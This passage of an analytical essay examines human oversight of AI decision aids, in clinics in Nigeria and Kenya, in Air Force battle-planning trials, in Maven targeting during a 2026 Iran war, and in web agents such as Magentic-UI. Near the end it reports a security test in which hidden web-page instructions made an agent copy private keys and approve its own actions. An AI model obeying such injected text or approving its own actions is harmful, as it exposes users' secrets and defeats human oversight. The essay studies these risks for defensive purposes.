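That Nigerian experiment is a useful check on the Kenyan results because its reviewers examined the patients themselves instead of relying on notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano. Community health workers with three years of training examined each patient and wrote a plan, which they could revise after receiving comments from a language model. Neither plan affected the patient's care. A doctor at the clinic separately examined and treated the same patient, then later rated the health worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which.

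The health workers often revised their decisions after reading the AI's comments, as doctors did in the trial where they answered before the AI. They changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, their diagnoses for 41 percent and their tests for 33 percent. They said the model had helped them provide better care in 95 percent of visits.

The doctors who had examined the patients found an error in 64 percent of the original plans, and the rate was less than one percentage point lower in the revised plans. The share of plans that omitted a needed medication fell by 2.5 points from 38 percent, but the number of useless tests rose by about a quarter. There was slight evidence that the comments prevented a few of the most harmful plans.

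Laboratory tests supported the doctors' view. After reading the comments, health workers added 27 tests for anemia and 15 for urinary tract infection, and each set found one patient with the condition. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that last case, the model had advised the health worker to confirm a positive test before giving malaria drugs, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drugs.

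The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the suggestions by whether they would bring the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's. About 53 percent would have done so, 35 percent would have moved the plan further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers were almost as likely to follow suggestions that moved the plan away from the doctor's (34 percent) as those that brought it closer (about 37 percent).

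This failure differs from the one in Kenya. In the panel's judgment, Penda's officers could have improved their decisions by following more of the red alerts. If the Nigerian health workers had followed more suggestions at random, they would have made about two more changes for the worse for every three for the better. They needed to choose better among the suggestions, and writing their own plan first did not give them the knowledge to do so. Forcing designs that make people answer before they see the AI's advice have the same limit.

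The two studies used different standards, however. The Kenyan panel judged whether advice was safe and appropriate, and a recommendation for an anemia test could easily meet that standard even if the test found nothing. The Nigerian study compared advice with a particular doctor's decision, which could be wrong. Penda's tool also showed red alerts only for serious concerns, whereas the Nigerian model commented on every plan.

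Abaluck and colleagues tested how much the choice of reviewer matters. They gave the written records of 59 patients to academic physicians, who found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The clinic doctors had rated plans for the same patients and found no significant improvement. The researchers had picked cases where the clinic doctors saw serious harm or a large change, so these patients were not typical. But the disagreement is a reason for caution about the Kenyan studies, in which physicians also judged the quality of care from written records.

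Neither a reviewer nor the critic can tell from the notes alone what the health worker overlooked. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the clinic doctor's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the doctor's. Three of the 12 safety reports in Korom and colleagues' study involved visits in which AI Consult could not have helped, because the officer never entered the necessary details or the patient left early.

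Much of the disagreement between the academic and clinic doctors concerned patients with high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academics valued this more highly than the clinic doctors did, perhaps because they better understood the long-term risks. The clinic doctors had met the patients, and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work or thought that it wasn't what the patient had come for. It is partly up to the patient whether to spend a visit on today's fever or on the risk of a stroke in ten years, and a program checking the plan can take that choice into account only if someone writes it in the notes.

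## US Air Force experiments with machine-written battle plans

The US Air Force has been testing software that writes battle plans for people to choose among, whereas in the Kenyan clinics people wrote the plan and software commented on it. It calls the tests DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each round, developers work for about two weeks in Las Vegas on tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then use the tools in a simulated war.

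Each of the three rounds in 2025 covered one step of planning. In DASH-1, the software worked out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable toward something on the map, such as attacking or resupplying it. In DASH-2, it matched weapons to targets. In DASH-3, it wrote whole courses of action for problems that included planning an airstrike and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

### What people could tell the software

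Before DASH-3, the battle managers and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, the briefing included the commander's intent, a broad statement of what the operation should achieve. It also had spreadsheets on missiles and jammers, with the probability that each would defeat a given target.

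A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of DASH-2 for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. When an order arrived, the software showed a ranked list of the weapons available in the area, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said the tools could rank options by the commander's intent and the changing situation.

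Battle managers also shaped the tools by talking to the developers, who often sat beside them and used their comments to improve the software. This gave the battle managers a lot of influence during the experiment, but they would not have developers beside them in a war. None of the Air Force's accounts describes a battle manager changing a priority in the software and getting a different list, as rover scientists could do by adding a constraint.

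It is therefore unclear how well the commander's intent steered the plans. The Air Force could test this by giving the same tool two statements of intent, one that favors destroying the target quickly and one that favors protecting the aircrews. If the top-ranked plans didn't change as officers expected, the statement of intent would be doing little to steer them.

Ohlund wants people to be less involved in writing plans. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, he says a human "in the loop" helps create the options. When the human is "on the loop", the computer makes all the recommendations and puts them in order, and the person makes some final decisions. This second arrangement is an answer-first design in which the computer gives a list instead of a single answer.

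### Speed and errors in 2025

| Round | People alone | Software or people with software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Baseline | Teams decided seven times faster; software produced three times as many valid options |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans viable |

The DASH-1 figures come from an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). Battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. Because they always used the tools second, practice may explain some of the sevenfold difference, but probably not most of it.

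Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the software in DASH-2 was about as accurate as people and generated 30 times more options. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team behind the experiments, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he says that the software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

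Both accounts can be true, because if people under pressure make many mistakes, a machine can match their accuracy and still make many itself. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single fix would have raised that share above 90 percent. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks.

The speed figures for DASH-2 are hard to reconcile. Eight seconds is 120 times faster than 16 minutes, but Ohlund said the recommendations were 16 times faster. Ten plans are also only about three times as many as three, not thirty times. The figures may refer to different tools or different parts of the task. They support the claim that the software was much faster, but not any particular multiple.

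DASH-3 produced the most striking comparison, in Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official release from January 2026. The best tool's plans were viable 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for plans by American, Canadian and British personnel. Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution:

- The organizers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One participant was an airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare.
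- The participants worked with unclassified approximations of the weapons data they normally use, and often forgot or misremembered the briefing.
- The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

The comparison is also between the best of seven teams' tools and people as a group, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. A fairer test would give battle managers familiar problems and the same cleaned-up data. The software might still do better, since it would retain all of the data and be unaffected by stress.

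Even a fair comparison of people's plans with the software's plans wouldn't show what happens when a person reviews the software's plan. DASH-2 also compared people working alone with people using the tools, and Air Force researchers collected data on workload and teamwork. But the published results don't include how often battle managers caught a bad plan or rejected a good one.

### More plans for the same reviewer

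In the earlier formula for team accuracy, a reviewer who rejects a good answer may replace it with a bad one. A list of alternative plans changes this because the reviewer can move to the next plan instead of writing one.

Suppose a reviewer rejects half of the bad plans and 5 percent of the good ones. If they write a replacement themselves, it is viable 48 percent of the time, as in DASH-3. The table shows how often the final plan would be viable, assuming faults occur independently from one plan to the next.

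| Viable plans from the software | Accept the top plan | Review it and write a replacement if needed | Review down the list until one passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 82% |
| 97% | 97% | 95% | 98% |

With the better software, this reviewer does harm by writing replacement plans but still helps by moving down the list of generated plans. Generating many plans is therefore useful even when the software plans much better than the reviewer.

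The advantage shrinks if the plans share a fault. If the software doesn't account for cloud, every plan will have the same flaw, and the next infrared weapon on the list will be no better than the last. The omission can also push bad plans toward the top, because the software counts the strengths of infrared weapons but not their main weakness that day.

Ranking a very large number of plans also tends to inflate the estimate for the top one. Suppose every plan has a 70 percent chance of success, but the software's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. On average, the top plan will look about 4 points better than it is when chosen from three plans, 8 points better when chosen from ten, and 14 points better when chosen from 300. The top plan is no worse than the others, but a commander who sees an estimate of 84 percent may take a risk that a 70 percent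 chance would not justify.

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At ten seconds per solution, a person would need almost 17 hours to look at everything one tool produced. In practice, the ranking determines which plans anyone sees, so whoever sets the ranking criteria may have more influence than the person who chooses among the top-ranked plans.

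More options can still widen people's thinking. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically use an aircraft to investigate something, but a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Battle managers may therefore find the software's most useful suggestions the hardest to check.

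A short list of plans that differ in important ways would probably be more useful than hundreds of variations. For a strike, the software could show the fastest plan, the plan that puts the fewest crews at risk and the plan that uses the fewest missiles, and explain the trade-offs of each.

### Controlled experiments on imperfect aids

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman, reports an experiment with targeting aids that were sometimes wrong. Eighteen participants matched enemy targets with friendly units. One aid organized the relevant information, while three others recommended matches, from a full list to a single best choice. The aids were right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

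Reliable help made people faster. When aids that were 80 percent reliable made mistakes, all three kinds of recommendation reduced accuracy more than the information aid did. At 60 percent reliability, mistakes by either kind of aid hurt performance. These results resemble those of the icing experiment and suggest that offering several options doesn't by itself protect people from bad advice. Eighteen participants are too few to show precisely how the length of the list matters.

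Rovira and colleagues recommended giving people information, or tools for inspecting the raw data, unless designers could guarantee reliable recommendations. For DASH, this might mean showing the weather over the target and each weapon's sensor type beside the ranked list. A battle manager could then notice the cloud without reconstructing the plan.

People's knowledge of AI also affects how they use it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in an international security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge showed automation bias, which leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

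This pattern raises the concern that brief introductions to AI could take people from distrust to too much trust. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a DASH-3 participant, began as a skeptic but came to trust the software because some of its plans were "about 80% solutions". She described them as a starting point to build on, which is a sensible use of them. Growing trust, which the Air Force presents as progress, is useful only if it helps people distinguish good plans from bad ones.

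The survey is weaker evidence about military staff than its size suggests. Its participants were members of the public, and the experimenters could not randomly assign them a background in AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the curve. Horowitz and Kahn also found that describing an aid as highly competent made a difference. Telling battle managers that a tool is 97 percent accurate could therefore change how they treat its advice, particularly if the figure came from carefully cleaned data.

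Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine Army and Navy air defense incidents in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* and warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious mistakes. Users can also err by trusting automation too little. The War Zone describes a test of AI assistants in fighter aircraft in which a pilot switched the assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him.

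### Linked tools and changing rules in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force connected the three kinds of tool from the previous year. One tool recommended actions against a target, the next ranked ways to carry them out, and the last added the support each would need (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Captain Adam Sochia said that a task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that they could complete five or six with the software.

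Errors can accumulate along such a chain. If each tool is right 90 percent of the time and any mistake ruins the plan, only about 73 percent of the final plans will be sound. A person who sees only the result may struggle to tell where it went wrong. If battle managers could correct the list of permissible actions before the software chooses weapons, they would catch some errors early and have a say over everything that follows.

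Battle managers often can't approve the plans themselves. Ohlund compared them to staff officers who prepare options for a general, and said the aim was to present the "highest quality menu of decisions" to the right commander. The commander's choice then depends on which options the software and the battle manager have left out. For example, a general who sees three ways to destroy a radar station may not learn that the software also found a way to jam it.

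Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the May data was still being analyzed, but that early trends again showed much faster decisions. Another round followed in July. Henley says in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the July scenarios included changes during the exercise to the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may attack. This was a good opportunity to see whether new guidance changed the software's plans. The release praises the speed of the human-machine teams but gives no figures for errors or for how the new rules affected the plans.

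### Turning a commander's intent into numbers

Software must score plans before it can rank them, and an Army prototype shows how much can depend on the scoring. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a system for leaders of small units, who often have only a few hours to plan. In one mode, the leader draws a route and watches a simulated squad follow it. In the other, software agents learn a plan by trial and error in the simulation, earning points for good outcomes and losing them for bad ones.

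In an attack meant to destroy an enemy squad, an agent earns 0.45 points for each enemy killed and loses 0.50 for each of its own soldiers killed. It earns another 5 points for eliminating the whole enemy squad and loses another 5 if its own squad is wiped out. It also receives tiny rewards and penalties for movement.

Suppose each side has ten soldiers. Ignoring movement, a plan that kills all ten enemies and loses nine friendly soldiers scores 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 points. A plan that kills nine enemies without losing anyone scores 4.05. The software would favor the first plan, but many officers would much prefer the second.

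These values come from an early prototype, and developers can change them. But in Corbett's design, the leader supplies only the mission, the terrain and the expected enemy, while the developers decide how many points a soldier's life is worth. A leader could approve a plan without knowing that the software had rejected one with no friendly deaths. Showing leaders the expected losses and letting them set a limit before the search begins would give them more influence than showing them more plans scored the same way.

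Corbett plans an in-person study of how the system affects leaders' mental effort and time. The study could also include a few plans that look good but contain a serious fault, to test whether leaders notice it. Some leaders could set their own limits on losses, to test whether those limits lead to plans they prefer.

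## Maven in the Iran war: human approval at the end of a fast process

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Their planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. An opinion article, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Like the Air Force's experimental tools, Maven speeds up planning and leaves the final decision to a person.

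### What Maven combines and where people approve

Maven combines satellite images, radar data, intelligence reports and other feeds in one program. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them, and compare ways of hitting them by factors such as fuel and munitions.

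Language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarize documents for Maven, but accounts of their role in targeting differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times story published in the Oman Observer, says that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

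Many targets enter the process long before Maven ranks them. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former defense official said that specialized analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance. After that, it is possible that nobody looks at a building again until commanders consider striking it. Albergotti writes that military lawyers scrutinize the list and reviewers go over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who notice something odd can also request a computer comparison of old and new images. Defense One (2026) notes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

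### How much time a thousand targets leave

Suppose the first day's list held exactly 1,000 targets, and reviewers checked it over the previous 48 hours. A reviewer who worked two 12-hour shifts without a break would have had 1,440 minutes.

| Reviewers | Minutes per target, with one check each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 72 |

A commander who approved every target personally would have had less than a minute and a half for each. A reviewer who looked up a recent image, compared it with an older one and searched a public map might need half an hour per target, so reviewing the whole list in the same time would take 21 people.

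The civilian-harm team at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, specializes in this kind of check, but it had shrunk from ten people to one, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). Other staff also reviewed targets, so the time per target may have been much longer than 1.4 minutes. Common Dreams quotes a letter in which Democratic lawmakers asked whether a person had verified the Minab target and at what point people review AI's work. The Pentagon has not answered publicly.

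Analysts had also worked on many of these targets years earlier. They could establish what a building was at the time, but detecting any later change required a recent check.

With so many targets, even a small error rate matters. If one record in a hundred were out of date, the list would contain ten wrong targets. Suppose the final reviewers caught half of them and mistakenly held back 5 percent of the valid ones. They would prevent five wrong strikes and delay about 50 valid ones. Team accuracy under the formula would fall from 99 percent to about 95, but delay matters little for a naval base, which will usually still be there the next day. Delay does more harm if the target is a missile launcher that could fire in the meantime, so a sensible review would apply different standards to the two.

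### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. Reported death tolls differ. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a United Nations mission's figure of 157. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports at least 175. Torpey's article gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

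The basic facts about the site are well established. The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and its building had once been inside the base. Satellite images cited by Livingstone show a wall separating the two by 2016. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

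A preliminary military inquiry concluded in March that the United States was responsible. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

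Accounts of the targeting process are less certain, because most come from anonymous officials. They say that US databases still listed the building as a military site. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the official target database. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. A letter from Senator Tim Kaine's office to the defense secretary likewise states that the school was repeatedly accepted as a legitimate target.

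The analyst's note could not change the outcome, because it never reached the people or the software preparing the strike.

According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The officials said some people at Central Command relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag old or contradictory records. It is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

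These accounts could be true even if, as officials told the New York Times in March, new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Someone had misclassified the building, or failed to reclassify it, long before Maven ranked it, but staff could still have relied on Maven to catch the mistake. This would be an omission error, which can happen even when software works as designed.

Questions remain open without the final inquiry. Lawmakers say Central Command received an initial version in April and has held on to it, according to a CNN story carried by the California television station KEYT. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether commanders used "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believes a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, the public does not know what that person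 saw, how long they had, or whether anyone told them how old the imagery was.

### More checking by machine

Central Command has since changed how it reviews targets. The military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. The software now reexamines the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command also uses more public information and has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

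These checks could well have saved the children in Minab. A computer can compare a building with Google Maps almost instantly, and as reliably for the four-hundredth building as for the first. Automated checks can reduce errors in the list before people see it and help reviewers catch the rest.

A warning tells a reviewer that something may be wrong, but it doesn't necessarily give people more ability to steer, because the reviewer still has to find time to investigate. Officials stress that Maven cannot remove a target by itself. A commander would have more influence by setting a rule in advance, for example that no building may stay on the list unless someone has examined an image less than 30 days old. If strictly enforced, the rule would keep unchecked buildings off the list however busy the reviewers were, much as MAPGEN kept rover plans within the scientists' constraints. Commanders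 would have to decide which targets justified an exception.

The new checks may also make users more reassured when Maven gives no warning. Before the strike, some users apparently took the absence of a warning as reassurance, even though Maven did not check for that kind of problem. Now that it does, that inference is more reasonable but still unsafe, because a converted building may have no website and look unchanged from above.

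Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If a reviewer removes a school from one strike list but nobody updates the school's record, it could appear on the next list. The Decoder describes the main database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry, with a replacement years behind schedule. Connecting that database to the tools where analysts record their doubts would let people's corrections affect what gets struck.

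### A finished report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war, after an intelligence report indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials found the error shortly before the planned operation.

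In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) quotes CNN's description of the report as "entirely false" and adds that military planes were already in the air. One of CNN's sources believed the incident had "almost started a war".

At Minab, an old record passed through Maven. In this case, an analyst's work with a chatbot became an official assessment, and commanders planned an operation around its conclusion. They had full authority to cancel the operation, but readers of a finished report have little reason to doubt a particular sentence. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data. She said AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

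Keating says the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias, but notes that CNN's report does not explain how the analyst used AI or how anyone discovered the error. The chatbot may have invented the cargo, as Torpey says, or the analyst may have misread a vague answer. Designers would learn more from how someone caught the mistake than from the mistake itself.

One safeguard would be to attach the supporting document to each important claim in a report. A planner who clicked on "nuclear components" and found only a chatbot's answer would know to call the analyst before launching aircraft.

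### Patriot and Lavender

People approved machine judgments under pressure long before language models existed. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and British investigators found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

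The time pressure before the Minab strike came largely from the decision to hit so many targets at once. A reviewer checking a building that has stood in the same place for years doesn't face the deadline of a Patriot crew, who may die if they wait for better information and the missile is real.

A similar question about human approval arose in Israel's war in Gaza. As Keating recounts, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that military personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system designed to identify members of Hamas, even though it made errors as much as 10 percent of the time. One officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

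The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts disagree about what Lavender was, but they conflict less about how people used it, because officers under pressure can examine targets much more quickly than the rules intend.

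If the magazine's account is accurate, giving the officers more time would not have been enough. With an error rate of 10 percent, 1,000 names would include 100 mistakes. An officer who checks only whether the target is a man will approve every man listed by mistake, whether the check takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Individual cases don't show whether AI has made strikes more or less harmful overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026), published by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, tried to look at the larger pattern in US strikes in Somalia. Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts for the two years on either side of that date.

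| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mainly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes with reports of harm also rose, but the first period had so few strikes that chance could easily explain that increase.

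Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting. But at about the same time, the Trump administration also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", loosened a rule requiring near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's total. Most of that year had passed before Maven reached Somalia, so the escalation began before Maven was used there.

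The counts also need care because Airwars collects reports of alleged strikes as well as those the military confirms. An article in Hiiraan Online warns that the Airwars data on Somalia can mislead people about trends if they ignore the caveats. The main obstacle is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi's analysis can show that documented harm grew after Maven arrived, but not that Maven caused the increase. Its more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence AI reduced harm, is sounder. Supporters who say AI did reduce harm would need to compare strikes with and without it under the same rules, and the military has the records to do this.

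Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State's leader, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and tore off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but the commander also needed to know who was in it.

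### When approval is nominal

Defenders of these systems argue that people remain in charge. In *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026), Admiral Cooper says that a human always decides what to strike and when, and that AI helps leaders make the right decisions faster. Albergotti's sources blame the Minab strike on the people who compiled the target list and missed changes that software could have detected. In their view, better use of AI would have made the strike less likely.

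Critics reply that a person's approval means little if they cannot judge what they are approving. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made this argument to Congress in September. Defense One took the Minab strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed the United States had not taken all feasible precautions.

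The defenders are probably right that a person approved the strike, and that person may be responsible for it. But that doesn't show that the person influenced the decision. If an officer would approve a strike whether or not the target was valid, the approval is nominal, even if the officer has complete legal authority.

An approver needs more than time. Even with an hour to review the Minab site, an officer who had only the database entry and Maven's recommendation would have found that they agreed, because Maven had drawn on the same outdated data. The officer also needed an independent source, such as a recent photograph, and a practical alternative to approving the strike, such as holding the target for a day until the photograph arrived.

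The strongest part of the defenders' case is that software could supply some of those sources, but its usefulness depends on the task. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Newer models may do better, and searching records for a school differs from recognizing a truck in a drone video. The figures are a reason to test each use separately before giving people less time to check the software's output.

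The critics' case can also understate how much control people had. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault. Officials cut the teams that look for risks to civilians, and ProPublica reports that they sidelined a plan to reduce civilian deaths. These decisions, mostly about pace and staffing, were made before anyone looked at an individual target, and they shaped the first day of the war far more than an officer approving one building could.

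A commander could use the same power to protect civilians by limiting the list to what reviewers can properly check. Ten reviewers who each worked two 12-hour shifts and spent half an hour per target could check 480 targets. To strike 1,000 on the first day, the commander would have to find more reviewers or openly accept that more than half the targets would go without that check.

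## AI agents that share their plan with the user

The officers who approved targets in Maven saw each one after others had largely completed the process. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser, can involve people earlier by showing them its plan before it starts. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype that does this for web tasks. Users can edit the plan, take over the browser partway through and veto risky actions.

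### Booking a shuttle with Magentic-UI

In one example, an employee needs a shuttle to work the next day. She types the request, and the agent drafts a plan as a short list of steps in ordinary language. She corrects the booking link, specifies her pick-up spot and accepts the plan. The agent then opens the booking site in a browser window that she can watch. When it starts choosing a seat she doesn't want, she pauses it, clicks on a different one and hands back control. The agent later asks her to enter her payment details and approve the booking. Afterward she can review its actions to check that it booked the right shuttle, then save the plan for next time.

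Some of these inputs affect more bookings than others. Her approval can only allow or stop one purchase, and her choice of seat affects one trip. But if she saves the plan, the pick-up spot applies to every later booking, even after she moves house, unless she remembers to change it.

Magentic-UI uses a two-stage "action guard" to decide when it needs approval. Developers first label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might open a menu or buy a ticket, so a language model judges each click. The agent also asks for clarification when a request is unclear, but its developers instruct it to try everything else before asking the user for help.

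### Simulated users and twelve real ones

Mozannar and colleagues tested the design on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which current models far outperform. It completed 30.3 percent of the tasks alone and 51.9 percent with a simulated user, a second copy of GPT-4o that had notes on how to solve each task. The agent asked this user for help in only 10 percent of tasks.

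The gain of 21.6 points probably overstates how much guidance helps. In 18 percent of tasks, the simulated user supplied the final answer because the agent didn't give one, and the user's notes often contained the correct answer. If all of those answers were right and the agent would otherwise have failed, they account for 18 of the 21.6 points. With a different simulated user, which had no notes but ran on a stronger model, the agent completed 42.6 percent of tasks. Both users had an advantage over the agent, so the test can't show how much guidance helps when the agent knows more than the person.

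The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. Participants often edited the plans, mostly to add personal preferences. They wanted to approve payments and emails, but half saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Several wanted a third choice besides approving or rejecting an action, so that they could tell the agent what to do instead. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website.

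Approval also has to be secure. The researchers tried 24 attacks on the agent, and none worked with its safeguards on. With the safeguards off, instructions hidden in a web page could get the agent to copy private security keys, or to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions.

### Editing the plan or checking each action

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people improves the results. The study gave 248 participants six simulated everyday tasks and an agent built on GPT-3.5, already an old model. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started. Others could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out. A third group could do both, and a fourth neither. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was sound and three for which it was flawed. The table shows how often the final result was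 correct.

| Task | Neither | Check actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Set an alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

The overall differences could easily be due to chance, but the effects are clearer within each of the three tasks. Editing fixed a few of the flawed plans for the currency task but spoiled some of the good plans for the alarm task. With a better agent, people would have fewer plans to fix and more to spoil, as is also true when they review an AI's answers. Checking the agent's actions helped with the trip task because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and an attentive user could notice and correct this.

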